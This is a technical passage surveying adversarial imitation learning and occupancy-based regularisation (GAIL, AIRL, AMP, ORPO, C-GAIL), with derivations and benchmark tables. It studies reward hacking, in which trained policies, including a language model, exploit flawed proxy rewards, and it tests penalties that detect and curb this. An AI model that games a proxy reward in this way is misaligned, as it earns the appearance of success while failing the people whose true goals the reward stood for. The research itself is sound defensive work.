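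FAIRL, the second discriminator-based method that Ghasemipour and colleagues tested, is meant to minimise the KL divergence in the opposite direction. Its reward is d · e^(−d), whose average under the policy is minus the KL divergence of μ_E from μ_π. However, updating the policy to increase this reward may not reduce the divergence, because the update does not account for how the reward itself changes with the policy. In the three-group example, FAIRL's reward is −0.61 for ordinary pairs and 0.15 for exploits, so an update would push the policy further towards the exploits. This makes FAIRL a weaker test of KL's direction, but does not affect the finding that both methods far outperformed behavioural cloning. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, trained more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks with different design choices and found that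 FAIRL's reward performed much worse than the other three. They suspect the cause is its exponential term, which can become very large.

The logit of AIRL's discriminator contains the policy's known log-probability log π(a | s), and a network learns only the remainder. Fu and colleagues designed AIRL to learn a reward function that would still work after the environment changed, and it performed about as well as GAIL on ordinary imitation tasks. Orsini and colleagues found that adding the known term to the logit significantly hurt performance. The previous section's hybrid estimator may have the same problem, although it uses the known probabilities of both policies, so its network learns only the state ratio.

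### How the sign of the reward changes episode length

The correspondence between rewards and divergences holds only up to additive constants. Adding 0.69 to every step's reward doesn't change which policy is best if all episodes have the same length, which Ghasemipour and colleagues explicitly assume in their derivation for finite episodes. In many tasks, though, the policy influences when an episode ends. A walking robot's episode typically ends when the robot falls, and a robot arm's episode may end when the arm reaches its target.

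GAIL's reward is always positive, so each extra step adds to the return. Kostrikov and colleagues show the effect in an environment with two ordinary states and a goal. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A second policy moves from state 1 to state 2, back to state 1, to state 2 again and then to the goal. The table gives the optimal discriminator's outputs for these two policies, with rewards computed using natural logarithms.

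| Move | Share of expert's moves | Share of looping policy's moves | D | Reward −log D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 to state 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.69 |
| State 2 to state 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1 | 0 |
| State 2 to goal | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1.10 |

With γ = 0.99, the expert's route has a return of 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10, or about 1.78, while the looping route has a return of about 2.44. The discriminator correctly classifies the backward move as one the expert never makes, but the lowest possible reward is zero, so the detour is not penalised and the policy can collect the first reward twice.

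In a still simpler test, Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5, so every step gave a reward of 0.69 regardless of what the policy did. On Hopper, a one-legged robot that receives a bonus for each step it stays up, the policy reached a return of about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's and more than that of behavioural cloning. A good score on such a task is therefore weak evidence that the discriminator has learned anything about the expert.

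The reward log(1 − D) has the opposite bias. It is always negative, so a policy can improve its return by ending the episode early, for example by falling over. AIRL's reward can have either sign, but early in training the discriminator easily distinguishes the policy's samples from the expert's, so most rewards are negative. Kostrikov and colleagues observed that AIRL agents then commonly learned to finish episodes early instead of imitating the expert.

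Their repair is an absorbing state, an extra state that the policy enters when the episode ends and never leaves. An additional input tells the discriminator that a pair belongs to this state. Standard implementations implicitly give it a reward of zero, but here the discriminator learns its reward r_abs from how the expert and the policy end their episodes. The return from the final step T becomes

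r(s_T, a_T) + γ · r_abs / (1 − γ)

If every pair, including the absorbing one, has the same reward c, an episode's discounted return is now c / (1 − γ) no matter when it ends. A constant offset therefore cannot favour long or short episodes. The repair also agrees with the definition of the occupancy measure, whose shares add up to one only if the time after an episode ends counts as time spent in the absorbing state. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) points out a practical drawback, which is that the programmer must modify the environment to turn finite episodes into infinite ones.

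Kostrikov and colleagues tested adding an absorbing state on two tasks in which a simulated robot arm had to reach or push a block quickly. With GAIL's reward and no absorbing state, the policy failed completely despite 600 human demonstrations. With the absorbing state, it quickly learned to imitate them. Orsini and colleagues confirmed the pattern on a larger scale. Without an absorbing state, GAIL's reward did much better than the alternatives in environments with episodes of varying length, but adding one removed this advantage. AIRL's reward then did best with demonstrations from trained policies, and GAIL's with human demonstrations.

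The same bias can affect policy regularisation. The average of −d under the trained policy is minus the KL divergence, so a KL penalty lowers the average reward per step whenever the occupancies differ. If the policy can end episodes, the penalty favours ending them early, unless the task reward outweighs this effect or the implementation includes an absorbing state.

### Adding a task reward

Pure imitation has no other source of reward. If the designer also supplies a task reward R, the discriminator can take a secondary role:

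maximise J(π, R) − λ · (divergence between μ_π and μ_E)

Kang, Jie and Feng (2018), in *Policy Optimization with Demonstrations*, used an objective of this kind for tasks with sparse rewards, where so few steps give any reward that a policy exploring at random may never find one. If the divergence is GAIL's, the policy trains on R(s, a) − λ · log D(s, a) at each step, so it receives some guidance long before its first success. Kang and colleagues describe the discriminator term as a form of reward shaping that changes during training. They proved that it can help policy improvement and reported state-of-the-art results on popular sparse-reward benchmarks, even with few and imperfect demonstrations. A combined objective suits imperfect demonstrations because the task reward gives the policy a reason to depart from flaws that pure imitation would reproduce.

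Adversarial Motion Priors apply the idea to animation. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *AMP*, wanted simulated characters to carry out tasks while moving like the people in recorded motion clips. A simple task reward specifies the goal, such as moving in a given direction at a given speed, and a discriminator supplies a style reward. Each has a weight of 0.5:

r = 0.5 · r_task + 0.5 · r_style

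Motion clips contain no actions, so the discriminator compares pairs of consecutive poses. Peng and colleagues also replaced the logistic loss with a least-squares loss, which trains the network to output a score S of 1 for recorded motion and −1 for the character's. The style reward is

r_style = max[0, 1 − 0.25 · (S − 1)²]

At the optimum, S equals 1 − 2D, so the style reward simplifies to 1 − D². This reward is 0.75 when the character's motion matches the clips and approaches zero for motion that never occurs in them.

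Peng and colleagues cite a proof that least-squares training minimises a form of χ² divergence, but their style reward behaves very differently from the χ² penalty in Theorem 5.1. In the three-group example, the style reward would be 0.84 for ordinary pairs, 0.52 for unusual ones and 0.09 for exploits. Raising the exploits' occupancy ratio from 20 to 2,000 would lower their style reward by less than 0.1, while a penalty based on e^d would grow about a hundredfold. With a style weight of 0.5, abandoning the recorded style lowers the total reward by at most 0.375 per step compared with matching it. Bounding the reward in this way makes training more stable but offers little protection against a task reward with large errors.

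The characters learned to combine movements that no clip showed together. One character, trained on separate recordings of walking and punching, learned to walk up to a target and punch it, with a task return of 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. Another learned to roll when it fell forward to get up faster, although no clip contained that move.

The recordings also limited what a character could do. Peng and colleagues trained policies to move at target speeds between 1 and 5 metres per second with three sets of clips:

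| Motion clips | Task return |
|---|---|
| Walking, jogging and running | 0.90 |
| Running only | 0.63 |
| Walking only | 0.46 |

The policies trained on walking clips never switched to running, even when the task reward favoured higher speeds. The discriminator term kept them close to the data, but it prevented a harmless and useful departure just as it would a harmful one. A designer who uses the method as a safeguard faces the same trade-off when choosing the reference policy.

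AMP imitated clips less exactly than older methods that follow them frame by frame. On a single backflip, its average joint error was 0.150 metres, compared with 0.076 metres for frame-by-frame tracking. On a front flip, the character tended to shuffle forward to avoid falling. This fits the bias of a never-negative reward towards longer episodes, since falling ended the episode on most tasks. Given many different clips, policies also tended to copy only a few. Peng and colleagues had to add a penalty on the discriminator's gradients to keep training from fluctuating.

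The reward formulas have changed little since. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) gives AIRL's reward exactly as it appears in Fu and colleagues' algorithm. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis's survey of recent work, *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), still lists adversarial methods beside behavioural cloning as one of the two main ways to learn from recorded states and actions. The data have changed more, and the survey describes a marked rise in methods that learn from an expert's states alone, as AMP does, and more attention to flawed demonstrations.

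### Matching an expert and departing from a reference

Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis stress that an imitation learner is generally meant to replicate the expert, not surpass it. Training therefore ideally ends with a policy whose data the discriminator cannot distinguish from the expert's. D is then 0.5 everywhere, and as Fu and colleagues note, the discriminator no longer contains a usable reward. A discriminator that is inaccurate at large occupancy ratios can slow training, but those ratios become rarer as the policy approaches the expert.

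In policy regularisation, training achieves nothing if the policy ends up identical to the reference. The policy should move away wherever the gain in task reward exceeds the penalty, so D should not settle at 0.5. Suppose the policy in the three-group example could choose its occupancies freely, with a KL penalty of weight λ = 0.5 and proxy rewards of 1 for ordinary pairs, 0 for unusual pairs and 2 for exploits. Its best occupancy for each group would be proportional to μ_ref · e^(R/λ). It would spend about 91% of its time in ordinary pairs, 1% in unusual pairs and 7.5% in exploits, which it would visit 7.5 times as often as the reference does. The discriminator would have to keep outputting 0.88 accurately for the exploits, because its estimate at that ratio stops the policy from visiting them even more often.

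## Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization: derivation, algorithm and results

Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO) trains a policy on the proxy reward minus a penalty computed from a discriminator. Laidlaw and colleagues introduced it in a 2023 workshop paper and developed it in a March 2024 preprint. Their theory at the time used the total variation distance (half the sum of absolute differences), but the preprint penalised the KL divergence, which they found more stable to calculate. The version published at ICLR 2025 penalises √χ², to match Theorem 5.1, and keeps KL as an alternative. The acronym also stands for odds-ratio preference optimisation, an unrelated method for tuning language models on preference data (*ORPO*, 2024).

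### From one divergence to a reward for every step

PPO needs a reward for each state-action pair, but √χ² is a single number for the whole policy. Laidlaw and colleagues get from one to the other by differentiating the objective. Write ∇ for the gradient with respect to the weights of the policy network. For any fixed function g(s, a), the gradient of its average under the policy is

∇ Σ μ_π · g = Σ g · ∇μ_π

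When g is the reward, a policy-gradient method estimates this sum from samples. So if another objective's gradient has the same form, the same method can optimise it with that objective's g as the reward.

The χ² divergence equals Σ μ_π² / μ_ref − 1, and its gradient is

∇χ² = Σ 2 · (μ_π / μ_ref) · ∇μ_π

Taking the square root divides this gradient by 2√χ², so the two factors of 2 cancel. The gradient of the full objective is then

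∇[J(π, R_proxy) − λ√χ²] = Σ [R_proxy − (λ / √χ²) · μ_π / μ_ref] · ∇μ_π

The expression in square brackets is the reward to train on. Neither the occupancy ratio nor χ² is known, so ORPO substitutes the discriminator's estimates. The ratio becomes e^d, and χ² becomes χ̂², the average of e^d − 1 over the policy's samples:

R′(s, a) = R_proxy(s, a) − (λ / √χ̂²) · e^d(s, a)

The KL version is simpler. As with AIRL's reward in the previous section, differentiating KL gives the logit plus a constant, and the constant drops out because occupancies always sum to one. The reward is

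R′(s, a) = R_proxy(s, a) − λ · d(s, a)

This version has no exponential and doesn't divide by an estimated divergence, so it is less sensitive to errors in the logit.

Both rewards are correct only for the policy that produced the samples, because the occupancy ratio changes whenever the policy does. ORPO therefore has to update its estimate of the ratio throughout training.

### The penalty in the three-group example

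The paper's main text uses e^d in the χ² penalty, as above, but its algorithm listing uses e^d − 1. The table gives both versions of the χ² penalty and the KL penalty for the three-group example, with λ = 1 and a perfect discriminator; negative values are bonuses.

| Group | Occupancy ratio | χ² penalty with e^d | χ² penalty with e^d − 1 | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.67 | 0.34 | −0.17 | −0.41 |
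| Unusual | 2.22 | 1.13 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Exploit | 20 | 10.2 | 9.69 | 3.00 |
| Average over the policy's samples | | 2.47 | 1.96 | 0.52 |

Subtracting 1 lowers every penalty by λ/√χ̂², which is 0.51 here. As with GAIL's reward, a constant shift like this affects which policy is best only when the policy can end an episode. With e^d, every step is penalised, even where the policy behaves exactly as the reference does. The penalty on such steps is largest when the two policies are almost identical, because √χ̂² is then close to zero. If χ̂² is 0.01, a pair with an occupancy ratio of 1 receives a penalty of 10 per step with e^d and none with e^d − 1. The average penalty is positive in both versions, so subtracting 1 weakens the incentive to end episodes early but does not remove it.

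The constant can also disturb training when episode lengths are fixed. PPO trains a second network to predict returns, and at γ = 0.99 a penalty of 10 on every step shifts the returns by 1,000 over a long episode. The shift changes whenever χ̂² does, so the network has to keep relearning it.

The version with e^d − 1 makes λ directly comparable with σ_proxy, the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the reference policy. Under that policy, the occupancy ratio has mean 1 and variance χ², so subtracting 1 and dividing by √χ² standardises it. The penalty therefore has mean 0 and standard deviation λ over the reference policy's samples, however far apart the two policies are, as long as the ratio and χ² are exact.

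Standardising also limits the penalty. If the reference policy spends a share q of its time in a group of pairs with the same ratio, the penalty on that group cannot exceed λ · √((1 − q)/q). For the exploits in the example, q is 0.01 and the limit is 9.95λ. The current policy's penalty is already 9.69λ per visit, so visiting the exploits more often would hardly raise it. The penalty per visit therefore depends mainly on how rarely the reference policy visits those pairs.

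For this example, the recommended weight from Theorem 5.1 is about 0.28. With proxy rewards of 1, 0 and 2 for the three groups, the e^d − 1 version would then give training rewards of 1.05, −0.17 and −0.71, moving the exploits from the highest reward to the lowest. A KL penalty with the same weight would leave the exploits marginally highest, at 1.16 against 1.11 for ordinary pairs, although raising the weight to 0.30 would reverse that order.

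### The algorithm

Laidlaw and colleagues write ORPO as a loop. Each iteration has six steps:

1. Run the current policy and record n trajectories.
2. Run the reference policy and record n trajectories.
3. Train the discriminator on both sets by gradient descent on the logistic loss.
4. Calculate χ̂² as the average of e^d − 1 over the current policy's samples.
5. Replace each reward in the current policy's trajectories with R_proxy − (λ/√χ̂²) · (e^d − 1).
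6. Update the policy with PPO on these relabelled trajectories.

The KL version skips step 4 and subtracts λ · d in step 5. The loop uses the reference trajectories only to train the discriminator, and it never uses the true reward.

Step 3 continues training the discriminator from the previous iteration's weights and stops before convergence, on the assumption that a few updates are enough to track a slowly changing policy. Liu and colleagues later found that the original implementation made too few updates for the discriminator to keep up.

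### Network sizes, clipping and trimming

All the experiments with a discriminator used the same discriminator architecture, with two fully connected layers of 256 units. Laidlaw and colleagues did not need to tune it for each environment. The policy networks varied from two layers of 128 units in the pandemic simulation to four layers of 512 in the traffic simulation. The glucose simulation used a recurrent policy network because the right insulin dose depends on past glucose readings and doses.

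| Setting | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomato |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training iterations | 250 | 260 | 500 | 500 |
| Steps per batch | 40,000 | 3,860 | 100,000 | 3,000 |
| σ_proxy | 0.0002 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Clipping limit δ | 10 | 0.1 | 10¹⁰ | 1,000 |

The discount factor was 0.99 throughout. In every environment except the tomato gridworld, the policy started as a copy of the reference, so training began with nearly equal occupancies. Most of the other PPO settings were chosen to make sure that a policy without a penalty would optimise the proxy well enough to hack it. This makes the test of the penalty demanding, but it doesn't show how often reward hacking would occur under ordinary settings.

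Two adjustments keep the exponential under control. The first clips the discriminator's contribution to the reward to the range from −δ to δ. The limits in the table differ by a factor of 10¹¹, and most are very loose. In the traffic simulation, with the best weight of 0.00004 and χ̂² equal to 1, the penalty reaches its limit only when the estimated ratio is about 250,000. In the pandemic simulation, with a weight of 0.016, it reaches its limit at a ratio of about 7. Clipping therefore affects the penalty on moderately unusual behaviour in the pandemic simulation, while in the other environments it mostly affects extreme outputs.

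The second adjustment calculates χ̂² as a trimmed mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest 1% of values. In the three-group example, this would lower χ̂² only from 3.84 to 3.73, because exploits make up a fifth of the policy's samples. If they made up less than 1%, trimming could remove all of them from the estimate. A χ̂² that is too low makes the penalty stronger, because the penalty formula divides by √χ̂². The exploits would still receive their own penalty in step 5.

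### The test environments

The experiments with a discriminator used three environments from an existing set of reward-hacking benchmarks and a small gridworld for illustration.

The traffic simulation has a highway with an on-ramp. The policy drives some of the cars, and the human-driving model that the reference policy imitates controls the rest. Liu and colleagues list acceleration and the distance between cars as terms in both the proxy and true rewards. The proxy reward also includes average speed, while the true reward also includes commute time.

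In the pandemic simulation, the policy sets the level of lockdown restrictions after seeing test results. The proxy reward gives infections a weight of 10, with much smaller weights for keeping restrictions low and changing them smoothly. The true reward also includes the political cost of decisions, with the same weight as infections. The reference policy imitates a mixture of hand-written strategies and ones that governments used during the COVID-19 pandemic.

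The glucose simulation is the insulin-dosing task from earlier sections. The true reward is a standard measure of health risk, and the reference policy imitates a conventional insulin controller.

In the tomato gridworld, the policy moves around a grid and waters tomatoes. A narrow corridor leads to a sprinkler square, where all the tomatoes look watered, so the policy receives a high proxy reward but no true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues trained the reference policy on the true reward, then made 10% of its actions random to leave room for improvement.

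### True reward at the best penalty weight

They ran each method five times at each of several values of λ. The next table shows each method's highest median true reward across these values. Higher is better. Traffic and glucose figures are in thousands. The figures for policies without a penalty come from the 2024 version of the paper, which reports the same medians for the KL runs.

| Training method | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomato |
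|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Action-distribution KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Action-distribution χ² | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| State occupancy KL | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | 7.62 |
| State occupancy χ² | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.3 | 9.07 |
| State-action occupancy KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 7.32 |
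| State-action occupancy χ² | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.5 | 9.17 |
| True reward, no penalty | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, the policy hacked its reward in all four environments. In each, some form of occupancy penalty produced a better policy than either action-distribution penalty. The difference was clearest in the glucose simulation, where the action-distribution penalties at best brought the policy roughly level with the reference, while the state-action χ² penalty closed about 86% of the gap between the reference and a policy trained on the true reward. This result fits the first section's argument about small changes in dose.

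The traffic results are less one-sided. The action-distribution χ² penalty reached −1.29, close to the best occupancy penalty's −1.15. The state-only χ² penalty reached only −2.18, barely better than the reference and well below both action-distribution penalties. An action-distribution penalty can therefore work well in some environments, but it has no guarantee equivalent to Theorem 5.1. Laidlaw and colleagues prove in Theorem A.5 that no such guarantee is possible, because for any f-divergence and any scaling of it, there is an environment where some policy beats the reference on the penalised objective but earns less true reward.

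In the pandemic simulation, even the best penalty, KL on state occupancies, closed only about a fifth of the gap to a policy trained on the true reward. It also beat both χ² penalties, contrary to what the theory would suggest. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried a much simpler method. They trained on the proxy without a penalty and kept the policy from the iteration with the highest true reward. This reached −9.18, better than any of the penalties. The method is impractical because it requires knowing the true reward at every iteration, but the result shows that training on the proxy alone produced better policies along the way than training with the penalties did.

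In the tomato environment, policies trained with χ² occupancy penalties scored above 9, while the policy trained directly on the true reward scored only 8.54. That policy evidently had not found the best solution, so its score in the last row of the table is not an upper limit.

Medians can also hide failures. In the traffic simulation, the KL penalty on state occupancies had a median of −1.34 but a standard deviation of 25.3 across its five runs. A spread that large would result if four runs went well and the fifth hacked its reward as badly as a policy with no penalty. Raising λ by a factor of 2.5 reduced the standard deviation to 0.20 but slightly worsened the median, to −1.47. The corresponding χ² penalty on state-action pairs had a standard deviation of only 0.06 at its best weight.

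### How wide the working range is

Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best λ using the true reward, which a designer would not have. The results at the other weights show how much the method depends on that choice. For χ² penalties, they tested weights between 1% and 100% of σ_proxy in each environment. The table gives the median true reward for the state-action version, in bold where it exceeds the reference policy's.

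| λ / σ_proxy | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomato |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −59.11 | −27.16 | −164.0 | 0.53 |
| 0.02 | −58.21 | **−11.17** | −127.0 | 0.60 |
| 0.05 | −54.35 | **−11.65** | −93.3 | **9.04** |
| 0.1 | **−1.35** | **−12.02** | **−55.2** | **9.16** |
| 0.2 | **−1.15** | **−12.18** | **−47.5** | **9.17** |
| 0.5 | **−1.38** | −12.34 | **−50.9** | **8.61** |
| 1 | **−1.85** | **−12.20** | −113.3 | **7.99** |

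True reward can fall sharply when the weight is too small. In the traffic simulation, halving λ from 0.1 to 0.05 of σ_proxy changed the median from −1.35 to −54.35. Even at 0.1, the standard deviation was 30.3, about what one would expect if two of the five runs had hacked the reward. The state-action version of the KL penalty showed a similar drop, from −1.25 at a weight of 0.0001 to −53.39 at half that weight. In the tomato gridworld, the smallest χ² weights gave less true reward than training without any penalty.

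In theory, too large a weight should only keep the policy at the reference, but in the glucose simulation it made performance much worse. At a weight equal to σ_proxy, the state-action χ² penalty gave −113.3, far below the reference policy's −72.6, and large KL weights had a similar effect. Discriminator error is a likely cause. When the two policies are almost identical, the true log ratio is close to zero everywhere and the discriminator's output is mostly noise. A large λ multiplies this noise, and the χ² version amplifies it further by dividing by √χ̂². Policies trained with the action-distribution penalties, which use known probabilities, stayed closer to the reference at large weights.

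Policies trained with a weight of 0.2 times σ_proxy beat the reference in all four environments, and this was the best weight tested in three of them. It was also the best for the state-only penalty in the pandemic simulation. This consistency is encouraging because σ_proxy can be measured without the true reward. But the weight recommended in Theorem 5.1 is λ = σ_proxy · √(1 − r²), which equals 0.2 times σ_proxy only if the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of 0.98. For a correlation of 0.4, as in the three-group example, the recommended weight is 0.92 times σ_proxy, which is close to the weight that failed in the glucose simulation. The best weights therefore came more from trial and error than from the theorem. A suitable weight may not exist at all. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) found none for many training runs in small gridworlds.

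### Training order and clipping

Laidlaw and colleagues varied two other parts of the algorithm while keeping λ at its best value for χ². They used state-only occupancies for the pandemic simulation and state-action pairs for the rest.

| Variant | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomato |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ORPO | −1.15 | −10.68 | −47.5 | 9.17 |
| Policy update before discriminator update | −1.24 | −11.51 | −48.2 | 8.97 |
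| Clipping limit 10 times smaller | −1.18 | −10.77 | −47.7 | 9.21 |
| Clipping limit 10 times larger | −1.24 | −10.73 | −47.9 | 9.20 |

Updating the policy before the discriminator means that the policy's penalty comes from a discriminator trained on the previous iteration's data. This made results slightly worse in every environment, most of all in the pandemic simulation, where the standard deviation also rose from 0.15 to 0.40. A delay of one iteration is therefore tolerable in these environments, but it has no benefit.

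Changing the clipping limit made little difference, so they conclude that it does not need precise tuning. Removing it caused numerical errors that stopped training. These results suggest that clipping mainly prevents overflow. In 32-bit arithmetic, e^d becomes infinite once the logit exceeds about 88, and a single infinite reward can ruin an update. In the traffic, glucose and tomato environments, even a limit ten times smaller would have clipped only extreme penalties. Only the pandemic test shows the effect of clipping ordinary penalties. With the smaller limit and χ̂² equal to 1, the penalty would stop growing at a ratio of about 1.6, yet the median fell only from −10.68 to −10.77. In that environment, it seems the penalty had to do little more than indicate which states the reference policy visits less often.

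### Language models without a discriminator

The language-model experiment used the same divergences but no discriminator, because the occupancy ratio there is simply ρ = π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s), as the first section explained. Estimating it with a classifier would only add error. Laidlaw and colleagues added one of these terms to PPO's loss for each sampled response:

χ² term: λ · (ρ + 1/ρ − 2)

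KL term: λ · (log ρ + 1/ρ − 1)

Under the trained policy, 1/ρ averages 1, so the two terms average λ times the χ² and KL divergences, respectively. Including 1/ρ makes each term zero when ρ is 1 and positive otherwise, which reduces the variance of the estimate. Unlike ORPO's penalty, the first term uses χ² rather than its square root.

The reference policy was a language model with 1.4 billion parameters. A reward model with 70 million parameters provided the proxy reward, and one with 8 billion stood in for the true reward. The best χ² weight gave a median true reward of 16.94, compared with 16.81 for KL. The two differed more in how reliably they worked across weights. All seven χ² weights from 0.0008 to 0.8 gave medians between 16.1 and 17.0, whereas KL needed a weight of at least 0.025 to stay above 16.

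Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, also compared the responses with the reference policy's. Across five runs, the policies trained with χ² won between 52.0% and 54.0% of comparisons. Those trained with KL won between 11.9% and 53.8%, a wide range caused by reward hacking in one run. This is good evidence for χ² over KL, but it doesn't show how well a discriminator would estimate the ratio, which was known exactly here.

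### Occupancy divergence as a sign of reward hacking

If occupancy penalties work because they track important departures from the reference policy, the divergence should be higher when a policy is hacking its reward. Laidlaw and colleagues tested this by dividing each training run into ten segments. They counted a segment as reward hacking if the policy earned more proxy reward but less true reward than the reference policy, then measured how well each kind of KL divergence separated these segments from the rest. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen hacking segment has a higher divergence than a randomly chosen one without hacking, so guessing would score 0.5.

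| Environment | Action-distribution KL | Occupancy KL | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| Pandemic | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.12 |
| Tomato | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| Traffic | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

The difference is largest in the glucose simulation, where the occupancy penalties also had their clearest advantage in training. In the traffic simulation, both divergences detect hacking almost perfectly, and both kinds of penalty worked. However, the segments come from runs where the proxy was known to be exploitable, so the scores give little information about false alarms when a policy departs from the reference for good reasons.

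The 2024 version also reverses the penalty, for cases where no trusted reference policy exists. After one policy had learned to hack its reward, a second was trained with a bonus for being far from it. In ORPO this only requires changing the sign of the discriminator term. State-action occupancies gave −1.07 in the traffic simulation, better than any penalty for moving away from the reference policy, and 5.59 in the tomato gridworld, where action distributions gave 1.98. Action distributions did better in the other two environments, with −10.4 in the glucose simulation and −8.4 in the pandemic simulation, against −93.2 and −14.2 for state-action occupancies. A bonus for distance from one bad policy does not specify what the new policy should do instead, so good results depend on whether optimizing the proxy reward happens to produce acceptable behavior.

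## Why joint training of policy and discriminator is unstable

In both GAIL and ORPO, the policy generates half of the discriminator's training data, and the discriminator supplies some or all of the policy's reward. Standard reinforcement learning assumes a fixed reward function, but here behaviour that earned a bonus in one iteration may incur a penalty in the next.

The changing reward also makes the return predictions of PPO's value network out of date. Until that network has learned from new data, the policy update compares actions against the wrong baseline.

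In *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)*, Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025) observed the changing reward directly in Adversarial Motion Priors (AMP). They trained a walking humanoid for 2, 5 or 10 million samples, then froze the policy and kept training the discriminator. The rewards for the frozen policy's motions still varied widely, though they varied less when the policy had trained longer.

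Joint training can fail through oscillation, saturation or explosion. The two networks oscillate when they repeatedly overshoot the point where both would stop changing. The reward saturates when a near-perfect discriminator gives almost the same reward everywhere. It explodes when the reward formula turns a large logit into an enormous reward.

### Oscillation in a model of GAIL

Luo, Pearce and colleagues (2024), in *C-GAIL*, used control theory to study why GAIL's returns swing up and down during training. They treated the discriminator's outputs and the policy's action probabilities as quantities that training adjusts directly, and replaced separate updates with continuous change. Their simplified version looks only one step ahead. For an action in a state that occurs with probability p, it gives

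dD/dt = p · [π / D − π_E / (1 − D)]

dπ/dt = −p · [log D + λ_H · (log π + 1)]

π and π_E are the probabilities that the policy and the expert assign to the action, and λ_H is the weight of GAIL's entropy bonus. The first equation moves D towards its optimum, π / (π + π_E). The second makes an action more probable when the discriminator classifies it as the expert's.

Training should end with π = π_E and D = 0.5. The first equation is then zero, but Luo and colleagues prove that the policy keeps changing, including in the full multi-step problem. At D = 0.5 the discriminator rewards every action equally, so only the randomness bonus still affects the policy, making it more random than the expert. Without the bonus, the desired state is an equilibrium. Luo and colleagues keep the bonus because it helps exploration and prevents overfitting.

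This result rules out an exact match, but the error can be tiny. Suppose an expert chooses between two actions with probabilities of 90% and 10%. If the policy's probabilities must also add up to one, the model has an equilibrium at 89.96% and 10.04% for λ_H = 0.001, the weight Arumugam and colleagues used. Even with λ_H = 0.1, the equilibrium is at about 86% and 14%. The missing equilibrium therefore does not explain large swings in return.

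The delay between the two equations better explains those swings. Suppose the policy slightly overuses one rare action and underuses another. D rises above 0.5 for the overused action, so the policy uses it less. When the action's probability reaches the correct value, D is still above 0.5, so the probability keeps falling and the error reverses. Without the randomness bonus, the equations imply that if the expert takes each action 10% of the time, each full cycle is 72% smaller than the last. At 1%, it is only 12% smaller, because rare actions give the discriminator little data for correcting its estimates. An occupancy penalty also most needs to be accurate for rare behaviour.

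### The C-GAIL regulariser

Luo and colleagues add a correction to each equation. The discriminator's correction is −k · (D − 0.5), which pulls D towards 0.5 with strength k. The policy's correction cancels the terms that would move the policy away from the expert. They prove that one-step training with both corrections converges if it starts close enough to the desired state.

The policy's correction requires the expert's action probabilities, which an imitation learner does not have. C-GAIL therefore uses only the discriminator's correction, as a penalty of (k/2) · (D − 0.5)², averaged over both datasets. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that this version has no convergence guarantee, even for one step.

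Averaging over samples also weakens the correction for rare actions. For the 1% actions above, adding −k · (D − 0.5) directly to the first equation with k = 1 would make each cycle 83% smaller than the last. With the averaged penalty, the pull on D is proportional to how often the action occurs, so each cycle is only about 15% smaller. The reduction may be larger in practice because a network shares weights between actions.

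The measured improvements are still substantial. Luo and colleagues added the penalty to Kostrikov and colleagues' Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC), using four expert demonstrations per task. The table shows the number of updates (in millions) needed to reach 95% of the return, and the final return with its standard deviation.

| Task | Updates, DAC | Updates, with penalty | Return, DAC | Return, with penalty |
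|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.13 | 0.08 | 5,098 ± 63 | 5,102 ± 6 |
| Hopper | 0.51 | 0.06 | 3,521 ± 37 | 3,586 ± 9 |
| Reacher | 0.02 | 0.01 | −10.6 ± 5.6 | −8.6 ± 1.5 |
| Ant | 0.92 | 0.34 | 3,268 ± 1,301 | 4,239 ± 43 |
| Walker | 0.43 | 0.41 | 4,559 ± 303 | 5,913 ± 147 |

The penalty reduced the spread on every task, most of all on Ant. It also more than halved the Wasserstein distance between the policy's states and the expert's, which is more relevant to an occupancy method than a higher return. With the original GAIL, values of k from 0.1 to 10 all made training faster and steadier.

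The penalty raised GAIL's average score in four of five Atari games, including from −7 to 429 in Q*bert, but lowered it from 1,474 to 1,389 in Seaquest. In DiffAIL, a variant with a diffusion model in its discriminator, the penalty lowered returns on HalfCheetah (5,362 to 4,837) and Ant (5,143 to 4,207). Without the penalty, those policies outperformed their experts, who scored 4,463 and 4,228, so the lower returns are consistent with closer imitation.

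### Saturation and explosion

*Multi-Modal Imitation Learning from Unstructured Demonstrations using Generative Adversarial Nets* (Hausman, Chebotar and colleagues, 2017) describes high discriminator accuracy as the first sign of unstable training. If every sample from the policy receives the same reward, no action looks better than another and the policy gradient vanishes. Rescaling the rewards does not solve this, because it magnifies noise along with any remaining differences. The paper's most effective remedy was to add random noise to the discriminator's inputs, which made policy samples harder to tell apart from demonstrations, and to reduce that noise as the policy improved. Another remedy is the Wasserstein critic. The survey *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations* (2025) explains that such objectives aim to keep the reward informative even when the discriminator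 is strong.

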